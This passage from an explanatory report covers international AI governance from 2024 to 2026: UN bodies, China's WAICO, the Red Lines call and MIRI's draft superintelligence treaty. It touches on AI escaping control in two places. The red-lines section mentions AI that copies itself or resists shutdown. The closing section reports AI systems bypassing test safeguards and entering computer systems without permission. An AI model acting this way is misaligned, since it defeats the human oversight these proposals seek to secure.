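Bayer gives a good argument for using this kind of power. She writes that an international body can compel cooperation only if it controls a bottleneck, as the International Monetary Fund does with its loans. The EU and the US control bottlenecks, unlike the OECD, UNESCO and the G7's Hiroshima Process. There are few other ways to make a rule on frontier AI have consequences soon. Bayer thinks chip controls could be somewhat effective, but warns that strict ones encourage smuggling, as America's ban on alcohol did in the 1920s.

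The EU's penalties are better suited to enforcing AI rules than American chip controls. A Chinese developer that meets the AI Act's requirements can sell in Paris, and one that breaks them can correct the problem. The chip controls are meant to slow a rival's progress, and may do so, but they don't reward safer AI. A Chinese developer can't get American chips by testing its models more carefully, because the new rule is based on where a customer has its headquarters. WTO retaliation must end when the losing country complies, whereas the chip controls set no requirements that a Chinese company could meet to have them lifted.

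The main objection to both approaches is that they split the world into blocs. A Chinese research institute makes this case in China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, contrasting American controls and exclusive groups with China's open models and its new organisation. The contrast looked weaker three months later, when China proposed its own export controls and promised easier terms for technology that the organisation's members need for joint work. In October the US also ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

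The blocs are still far from complete. The EU applies its rules to American and Chinese developers alike, people in most countries can use models from both, and Washington and Beijing opened a dialogue on AI in September 2026. But the chip rule may push some countries to choose between them. A Brazilian or Malaysian data centre operator that wants a steady supply of American chips now has a strong reason to turn away large Chinese customers, even if neither has broken any AI safety rule.

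## 2024 to 2026: new intergovernmental bodies at the UN and in Shanghai

The EU, the US and China wrote their market rules and export controls without giving other countries a vote. Since 2024, governments have also created AI institutions that any state can take part in. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have an equal vote, set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI. China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026.

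### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

On 22 September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a declaration on subjects from peacekeeping to outer space. One of its annexes, the Global Digital Compact, has the international governance of AI as the last of its five objectives. Under that objective, governments promised to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue, both of which the UN's advisory body on AI had recommended that month. The advisory body had also proposed a global fund, but governments only asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI training and infrastructure in poorer countries.

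On the day the Pact came before the Assembly, Russia proposed adding a paragraph saying that the UN should not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote.

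The Compact did not settle how the two new bodies would work. Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on that, which ended on 26 August 2025 when the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, again without a vote. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China (a large bloc of developing countries), said that AI's benefits depended on a fair and inclusive international framework, and that developing countries had to take full part in shaping it. Denmark, speaking for the EU, put more emphasis on sharing expertise. It expected the new bodies to spread knowledge and build skills, especially in developing countries, as Xinhua reported.

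The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution to create a body, appoint its members and fund it, but it can't impose rules on what states do about AI, because the UN Charter only lets it make recommendations on such matters. The new UN bodies could therefore have no more force than soft law.

### How the UN chose forty experts

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The selection works like this:

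1. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates. More than 2,600 people came forward for the first panel.
2. He draws up a list of 40, looking at expertise, the mix of disciplines, and the balance of regions and of men and women. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are not eligible.
3. The General Assembly appoints the people on the list.
4. The panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

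The first list of panel members included two Americans and two Chinese, the most the rules allow from any one country. The Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The US and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate objected to the panel itself and called it an overreach of the UN's mandate. One country can't block the Assembly, so the panel went ahead, whereas a similar American objection has kept the WTO's Appellate Body empty.

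The panel's main job is to produce one report a year summarizing existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the panel's mandate excludes military AI.

Suppose published research showed that a certain type of model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The panel could describe the evidence and say how strong it was, but it could not advise governments to license such models. It also has no power to inspect a laboratory or make a company answer questions. If the most important test results were inside a company, the panel would have to wait for someone to publish them or for the company to volunteer them. This is a serious handicap because companies know much more than anyone else about their own models.

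Governments approve the AI panel's members, but they don't have to approve its text, as they do with IPCC reports. The panel can therefore work faster and write more bluntly, but no government has accepted its findings, and any government can later say that it disagrees.

The panel's first members had about five months before their report was due. In their preliminary report (2026), they promise to assess the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. They call the potential benefits of AI enormous and find that it can help with the UN's development goals and advance the health sciences if people adopt it thoughtfully. No government is likely to object to these findings. The report matters more as a start, because it is the first assessment of the evidence by a body whose members the whole UN appointed, and the panel can be more specific in 2027.

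### Two days in Geneva

The panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the other body that resolution 79/325 created. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside other UN meetings to save money and travel. The UN's advisory body had suggested meeting twice a year. The Dialogue lets governments discuss international cooperation and share what they have learned. Its agenda covers safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in skills and infrastructure, human rights, open-source models and ways to make different national rules work together. Like the panel's work, it excludes military uses. Companies, researchers and civil society groups can attend, which is unusual for a government-run process.

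The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, after months of consultations on several continents. Its co-chairs, Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The co-chairs argued that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone" and described where participants had moved closer and where gaps remained.

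The main product of the first UN dialogue on AI is a co-chairs' summary, in which two diplomats wrote down what they had heard. It commits nobody, and in legal terms it is softer than the Bletchley declaration. Governments endorse a leaders' communiqué or summit declaration, so researchers can later assess whether they kept their promises.

The second session, due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, should attempt more. Its co-chairs are expected to work towards "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI internationally. If governments agree on any, these will feed into a review of the whole Global Digital Compact that the Assembly has planned for its 2027–28 session. Such an agreement would bring the UN about as far as the G20 got in 2019, though with far more countries taking part.

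Protecting children from AI-related harm was a recurring theme, and it may be the best subject for a common text. Nearly every state has ratified the UN's Convention on the Rights of the Child, so governments would only have to agree on how existing duties apply to chatbots and generated images. The US, where many of the relevant companies are based, is the only UN member that has not ratified the convention.

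### China's proposal and its first signatories

China proposed a world AI organisation on 26 July 2025, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a communications organisation of post-Soviet states. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea that November at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the Chinese government was publicly stepping up preparations by June 2026. An agreement was signed less than a year after the proposal, whereas the UN took eleven months just to settle the terms of its panel and dialogue.

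The 29 founding countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before the next Shanghai conference opened. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists deputy prime ministers or other senior officials from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela as founders. Twelve of the 29 were Asian countries and ten were African, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The US and the EU's members did not join.

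On 30 and 31 July, eight more governments signed: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), another notice from the Chinese ministry, lists all eight. On 9 November a ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said there were 38 founding members, according to Xinhua. That is about a fifth of the UN's membership and fewer than the 47 governments and institutions that adhere to the OECD's AI principles. The two groups overlap very little, although Brazil belongs to both.

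### What the agreement contains

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has written the most useful legal commentary on the agreement. These are the articles that he discusses:

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 2 | Four purposes: AI that serves people and is available to all, wider cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, a smaller gap between countries in access to AI, and joint work on risks |
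| 3 | Civilian AI only. The organisation matches members that need AI with members that can supply it, trains people, coordinates strategies, rules and technical standards, encourages open-source work, and cooperates with the UN and other bodies. |
| 5 and 6 | A Council that takes the decisions and can create further bodies, and a Secretariat. The Council elects its chair with regard to geographical balance. |
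| 7 | Decisions by consensus, or by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails |
| 9 | Money from members' yearly contributions, other governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and the organisation's own projects |
| 10 | Membership open to any state, with the Council's approval |
| 15 | Entry into force after three ratifications |
| 17 | Withdrawal with at least one year's notice |

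The safety provisions are limited. The last of the four purposes covers risks and the aim of safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI, but none of the functions in Article 3 involves testing models, licensing developers or limiting what anyone may build. Most of the functions concern the supply of AI, through more training, more open-source software, and a meeting place for countries that want AI and countries that sell it. Governments in countries such as Senegal or Laos may well consider this more urgent than the risks of frontier AI. It also fits China's stated plans, since Guo told reporters that the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and skills in developing countries.

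Limiting the organisation to civilian AI makes it easier for governments to join, because they do not have to discuss their weapons. The Council of Europe's treaty and both UN bodies have similar exclusions. However, civilian and military AI are hard to separate, and the organisation could help members acquire systems that their armed forces also use.

Magliveras may be too hopeful in thinking that WAICO might one day produce hard law, meaning binding principles and guidelines that would need no separate treaty. Article 3 lets the organisation "align and coordinate" rules and build consensus on policy, language that states normally use when they want to stay free to disagree. The Council clearly has power over the budget, new members and its own procedures. Telling Brazil or Russia how to regulate an AI company would go far beyond that, and a government that disliked the instruction could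 leave with a year's notice.

He describes no tribunal, inspection or penalty either. Many founding treaties include a short clause on disputes about their meaning, but one here would make little difference. Members could use it to argue about unpaid contributions or the Secretariat's legal privileges, but a court can't rule that a country has broken an AI rule if the agreement contains none precise enough to break.

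Under the financial article, members' contributions will follow the system of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. That system has ten contribution classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also take a country's wealth into account. The organisation can also accept money from companies, as long as the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. An AI developer could therefore help fund the body that coordinates the standards for its products. The Council would have to decide when a donation amounts to influence, which would be harder if the organisation depends on the donor.

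### How many votes carry a decision

The Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of all its members are present. It must first make "every effort" to reach consensus. If that fails, a proposal passes if two-thirds of the members "present and voting" support it.

Two-thirds of the 29 members is 19.33, so 20 must attend. If exactly 20 attend and all vote, a proposal needs 14 votes, because two-thirds of 20 is 13.33. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which is just short of two-thirds.

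| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes to pass if only that many attend and all vote | Votes to pass if every member attends and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Abstentions can lower these numbers. Under the General Assembly's rules, a member that abstains does not count as voting. If WAICO's Council adopts the same rule and five of the 20 members at a meeting abstain, only 15 are voting, and ten of them, just over a third of the 29 members, can carry the proposal.

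The organisation can start with three members. Magliveras warns that two of them could then hold a meeting and one could decide alone. That could happen only if the other abstained, because when both vote, a two-thirds majority requires both to agree. His broader worry still holds, since an organisation with "world" in its name could take its first decisions with the consent of two governments.

These rules give China no formal veto. If it were one of three members, the other two could outvote it, and in a Council of 38 it would need twelve allies to block a proposal if every member voted. It would still have influence as the host, the founder and the only member with several leading AI developers. Governments that hope for Chinese technology or investment will be reluctant to vote against it.

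The rule protects WAICO from the kind of deadlock that left the WTO's Appellate Body without members, because one dissenter can delay a decision but the others can eventually vote. The WTO's members are afraid to do this, partly because so much money depends on the outcome. Majority votes are much easier to accept in an organisation whose decisions have little effect on the losing side.

### Two of three ratifications

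China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The one-sentence decision contains no reservation. Guo said three days later that China had taken the lead, which implies that nobody had ratified before it. On 18 November, Kazakov (2026) reported for the Russian state news site Vesti that Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify China. If no other government ratified or accepted the agreement in those twelve days, Russia's acceptance is the second of the three it needs.

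WAICO got two consents in about four months, while the Council of Europe's AI treaty had one after two years. A low threshold helps, but the larger reason for WAICO's speed is probably that its members take on so few obligations. A government that joins has to pay its contribution and send someone to meetings, whereas Switzerland needs a new law before it can ratify the European treaty.

Starting early with few members is also risky. Magliveras points out that nobody knows when the other signatories will join, and that the organisation's future would be in doubt if membership did not grow. The early members would have to share the costs, and some might leave. China could presumably cover a shortfall by itself, which would keep the organisation running but make it harder to present as a global body.

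### The two bodies and the WTO's five functions

| Function | UN panel and Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | None. The Dialogue may reach common understandings in 2027, which would be soft law. | Coordination of members' rules and standards, with no clear power to bind a member that disagrees |
| Monitoring | The panel reviews research on AI. Nobody reviews what governments or companies do. | No inspections or compulsory reports among the articles that Magliveras describes |
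| Judging | None | No tribunal among those articles |
| Penalising | None | No penalty among those articles |
| Giving states a reason to join | Every UN member can already take part, and staying away costs little. | Training, contacts with suppliers, joint projects and perhaps easier access to Chinese technology |

The UN's supporters would call this the wrong test, since the panel and the Dialogue were not designed to enforce anything. The Center on International Cooperation thinks the UN's value lies in bringing every country together on formally equal terms, with outside groups present, which the G7, the OECD and the AI summits can't do. This argument has some merit. The UN's advisory body found that 118 countries had no part in any of the seven earlier initiatives, and those countries can speak at the Dialogue. A binding regime would need their consent, which they are more likely to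 give if they have seen the evidence and taken part in the discussion.

The centre admits that equality has a downside. The UN again faced a trade-off between breadth and depth, and it chose breadth almost entirely.

In September 2025, a month after the Assembly created the two bodies, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The panel is not allowed to recommend policies, so the objection makes more sense as a warning about what the panel might lead to. There is some precedent for this, since the IPCC's first report in 1990 helped start the talks on a climate treaty. Magliveras, by contrast, regards the UN's discussions as largely meaningless and thinks they cannot produce binding law, which in his view leaves a gap that newcomers such as WAICO will try to fill.

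WAICO's defenders, most of them in Chinese state media, argue for it on grounds of representation. Xu (2025), a commentator for the broadcaster CGTN, welcomed the proposal as a pivotal step at a time when the world's technology was splitting apart. After the ratification, Economic Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, argued that governance was badly fragmented and lagging behind the technology, and that developing countries had far too little say in it. The UN's own count supports the last complaint. The complaint about fragmentation is harder to reconcile with China's decision to found another organisation. China answers that WAICO will work with the UN, and Article 3 lists convergence with the UN process among WAICO's functions.

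Critics read that clause differently. Magliveras cites a Carnegie Endowment paper's suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to influence debates at the UN. Thirty-eight states that have already agreed on a position in Shanghai would carry weight in the Dialogue. Western governments do the same when they bring texts from the G7 and the OECD, so the method is hard to condemn. It becomes more worrying if members feel unable to disagree with China, their host. Magliveras also reports the view that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa.

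China has promised WAICO's members a benefit that is not in the organisation's agreement. Its draft export controls of October 2026 include easier terms for technology that members need for joint work. If the final rules keep those terms, WAICO will be the only worldwide AI body whose members get something of commercial value that outsiders don't. Ho and colleagues had proposed a similar incentive.

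However, China's commerce ministry would control the licences, rather than WAICO's Council. China could withhold a licence from a member that had done nothing wrong, or grant one to a member that ignored all of the Council's safety standards. The offer would encourage safer AI only if China tied its licences to agreed rules and let someone else judge who had broken them. Nothing in the draft or in the articles of the agreement that Magliveras describes requires China to do either.

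## 2023 to 2026: draft treaties with inspection and penalties

Most 2023 proposals described institutions and left the treaty text to diplomats. By late 2025, people outside government had drafted some of that text. Unlike WAICO's agreement and the Council of Europe's treaty, their drafts would limit what developers may build. The drafts also provide for inspectors and penalties, but no government has adopted any of them.

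### A deadline at the end of 2026

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two civil society groups, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", or universal bans on certain uses and behaviors of AI systems, and to back them with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

More than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed by July 2026. They include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), 11 former heads of state and ministers, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international chemical weapons inspectorate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai also signed. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had promised a safety framework at Seoul and missed the deadline.

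Some of the organisers' examples of possible red lines concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide nuclear launches, using it for mass surveillance or passing it off as human. Others concern what a system can do. They would ban deploying AI that helps to make weapons of mass destruction, and developing AI that copies itself without permission or that people can't shut down at once. The organisers endorse none of these in particular and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. That made the call easier to sign, but it postponed agreement on the definitions, which governments find hardest.

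The call's deadline is also less demanding than it appears, because the organisers' timetable for 2026 ends with a UN resolution or ministerial statement that would only start treaty negotiations. In the first six months, they held six workshops on red lines in five countries, where participants repeatedly named the same six dangers, from weapons of mass destruction to harm to children. This is mildly encouraging, though the participants probably agree more than their governments do.

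A year after the launch, the organisers used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to ask governments again to open negotiations. Their most urgent demand was now a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). By 5 December, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not agreed on any red line with a means of enforcing it.

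### A complete draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the draft limits things that inspectors can count, namely chips and the arithmetic operations used to train a model.

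| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | The developer hands over its code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, with possible exemptions for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine |
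| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10<sup>23</sup> |

These limits are strict. The ban starts at a tenth of the compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in mid-2025, was trained with about three times the permitted compute. People could keep using existing models, but developers would have to stop building better general-purpose ones, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

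Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would move these clusters to declared sites and register the type, number and location of the chips. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

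The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they include it because better algorithms would otherwise let developers get around the compute limits.

### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the US and China, would run the treaty. It would act by consensus, and each Council member could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. The Council could also amend the treaty for every country that joined, while other governments could only make suggestions.

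A government that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. It could also ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and if the Council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. On finding a violation, the Council could order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. This process would be far quicker than WTO dispute settlement.

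The consensus rule is the weak point, because it would require China to approve a challenge inspection in China and the US to vote for a finding against itself. The GATT had the same defect until the WTO's founders reversed the voting rule.

The draft gets around this by letting members act alone. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. It should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, and it would have to explain publicly what would make it stop. It would not need the Council's permission, though the Council would review the action. Other members would promise not to retaliate. MIRI's draft would thus let members judge and punish one another on their own, even by force, a right that WTO members give up.

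Countries outside the treaty would face the same threat. They could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, although they could rent computing power in monitored data centres. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Access to chips is therefore the main reason to join the treaty, much as access to markets is the main reason to join the WTO.

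The legal basis for attacking a non-member looks weak. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Scher and colleagues argue that a threat of this scale and speed may justify acting first. Their precedents include the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which might not reassure a government deciding whether to sign.

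### From operations to chips and weeks

Suppose a government wants to train a model in secret with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level at which the ban begins, and to finish in four weeks. The number of chips it needs depends on some assumptions:

- It uses Nvidia H100s, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice as many in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic.
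- It trains in 8-bit arithmetic and gets half of the chips' top speed, so each chip performs 989 trillion operations a second.
- The chips work together as one system, day and night, without breakdowns.

Each chip performs about 8.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day, so 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take one chip roughly 11,700 days, or 418 chips 28 days. At 2025 prices, 418 chips would cost about $13 million. If the government trained in 16-bit arithmetic at the same efficiency, it would need twice as many chips.

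| Operations | Rule that starts at this level | H100s needed to finish in four weeks | Time with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | Inspectors' approval in the MIRI draft | 5 | 7 days |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban in the MIRI draft | 418 | 2 years |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | Presumption of systemic risk in the EU | about 4,200 | 20 years |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | China's proposed export licence | about 42,000 | 200 years |

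The draft exempts clusters of up to 16 chips because, as the last column shows, 16 chips could cross the lower threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the banned level.

A data centre with 418 chips may be hard for inspectors to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can easily find one with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. A government could therefore break the treaty's central rule in a building that its rivals might never notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers rogue data centres hard to detect, and recommends tracking the chips instead.

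### Ways of checking

Verification would probably combine several methods, because each has gaps.

Counting chips works best at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate production of the special memory that AI chips need. To trace chips already sold, investigators would have to rely on sales records, electricity use and interviews with the technicians who install them. Taiwan's status complicates inspection, since China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear treaty.

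**Monitoring data centres** means finding out whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. With the methods of 2025, training a model required chips to exchange far more data than running one did, so a data centre with slow cables between its chips could answer users' questions but not train a large model. Power use and network traffic give further clues. Inspectors could also rerun some of an operator's declared jobs and compare the results.

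**Inspectors on site** could do much of this without new technology. The US already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. But a data centre may hold military secrets or customers' private data, so its owner has good reason to limit what inspectors see.

Whistleblowers could report violations that inspectors miss. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough that a large secret project would attract notice. Their draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation and offer informants and their families asylum. This approach is likely to be least effective in countries where informing is especially dangerous.

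### What is ready

The estimates in the table come from Scher and colleagues, who took the development time for secure chips from a 2024 study.

| Task | How soon governments could do it |
|---|---|
| Find the largest data centres | Within days or weeks |
| Track new chips from the factory | With existing methods, if the chipmaking countries cooperate |
| Check how declared chips are being used | Now, with inspectors constantly on site. Chips that they could not check would have to stay off. |
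| Build chips that can securely report their own use | After two to five years of development, plus one or two years to retrofit existing chips or about four to produce new ones |
| Check what people do with finished models | Unclear, and harder as models become more capable |
| Rule out secret research by a small team | Perhaps never with much confidence |

Later work is not much more optimistic. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December 2026), David (in Somerville), a blogger who disclaims any expertise, wrote that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and better tools would let the data centres restart. Specialists are also cautious. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study by Chinese and Western researchers,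 concluded that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing.

Lack of time may be a bigger problem than lack of ideas. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on the history of nuclear arms control to argue that technical work on verification should start now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. In July 2026, leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that it may be very difficult to design checks that a cheater could not defeat with the help of a highly capable AI system.

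### A treaty that lets development continue

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder "conditional" treaty. A developer could train models above a compute threshold as long as it passed audits of its models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if the risk became unacceptable. The organisers of the Red Lines call have sketched a similar arrangement, in which national regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body would verify that the systems stayed within the red lines.

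| | MIRI's draft | A conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | No larger models until governments are satisfied that they are safe | Larger models are allowed unless the auditors find an unacceptable risk |
| Who checks | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Mainly national institutes, working together |
| AI research | Partly banned | Mostly free |
| What governments must be able to do | Find chips, and check how people use them | Judge whether a particular model is safe |

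Governments would have to give up much less under a conditional treaty, so more of them might sign. Part of it also looks easier to verify, because auditors can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whereas nobody can easily prove that a country has no secret laboratory. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly think that rules can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can audit.

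Yet it depends on tests that can detect a dangerous model, and on running them early enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably, so they prefer to limit compute. A company might also use a dangerous model internally before anyone audits it. The AI Safety Connect statement therefore calls for an authority that would make developers demonstrate safety before internal use too.

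National enforcement leaves another gap. In the Red Lines sketch, a regulator would penalise companies in its own country, but a government that failed to penalise them would face no penalty itself.

### Cheaper training

Compute thresholds become less effective as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third every year. The secret model in the example took 418 chips. After one year, a government could train an equally capable model in four weeks with about 140 chips, and after three years with 16, a number the draft lets anyone keep without monitoring.

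Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the most capable models will probably still need the most compute, so a threshold will still cover them even when developers can reproduce older capabilities with less compute than the threshold. This helps a conditional treaty, which mainly depends on identifying who is building the largest models, but not a treaty meant to prevent anyone from having a particular capability.

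MIRI proposes banning research that makes training cheaper, and lowering the thresholds if some progress continues anyway. Lowering them repeatedly would eventually mean monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. The research ban would therefore have to work, but it is also the hardest part to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers might make the next breakthrough. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues assumed that existing models would contribute little to such research. The developers' appeal of July 2026 suggests that this no longer holds.

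### Inspectors and secrets

The draft includes some protection against the leaks that the US and China would each fear. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, sensitive sites could rely more on automated checks, and governments could not access models they had not trained unless the owner agreed.

Other clauses weaken that protection. A developer in the monitored range would have to submit its training code, and the technical body would pass everything relevant to compliance, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing. An American company's code could apparently reach the Chinese government as a result. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan but consider them less serious than the danger of a race. A government that sees less danger in a race will weigh these risks differently.

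Better technology might ease this conflict, for instance by letting a developer prove how it used its chips without revealing its code. Panda also advises against planning for the worst case. A treaty that had to catch every possible form of cheating would need inspections that no government would accept, but one that was likely to expose large violations might be enough.

### Punishing a great power

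A small country could hardly withstand a joint chip embargo by the US and China, but it is much harder to imagine either of them punishing the other. A strike on a Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state, so China might reasonably doubt that the US would carry it out. The threat would be most dangerous if only one side believed it.

Economic pressure is more plausible. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US should use the threat of "throttling" to obtain a deal that binds both countries. This could get China to negotiate, but it would not settle who would punish the US if it broke the deal. China has shown with rare earths that it can retaliate, so each side has some means of hurting the other.

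The most credible penalty may be the end of the agreement. If one side cheats, the other can leave and resume training. The US left a 1987 missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. The threat of leaving deters a government only if it values the other side's restraint more than its own freedom to race, and only if each side can detect cheating before falling too far behind.

Scher and colleagues mention an alternative they left out of the draft. The US and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or locks that stop the chips unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Either would be closer to the WTO's authorised retaliation than an air strike, because the victim would withdraw something the cheater needs. Both would require secure hardware that does not yet exist, and armed forces would hate to depend on chips a rival could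 turn off.

### An enforcer with too much power

A body that can close data centres, question scientists and restrict research could also suppress a commercial rival or a political opponent. In the MIRI draft, most of the world's governments would have to accept amendments that two countries wrote. If one of those two bombed a data centre on a pretext, the Council could not reprimand that country without the country's consent.

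Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people with unrivalled power. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it will not persuade a government that doubts the danger, or one that fears the US and China more than it fears any company. The draft's main safeguards are the two vetoes, public explanations for the use of force, and a conference every three years where the other members could discuss the treaty but not change it.

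A larger Council would be fairer but slower, and each new member with a veto could block an inspection. Majority voting would prevent a single member from doing so, but the US and China would then have to accept that other countries could outvote them on their own security. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

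## September to December 2026: governments ask for oversight of frontier AI

Researchers and campaigners published the draft treaties of 2025, but they had no power to negotiate a treaty. In September 2026, heads of government began asking for some of the same things, though in much weaker terms.

### Why leaders took up the subject

The leaders gave their reasons in a joint text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). AI systems had recently bypassed the safeguards in their tests and entered real computer systems without permission. Leading scientists and executives were also warning that AI might develop faster than anyone could manage its risks.

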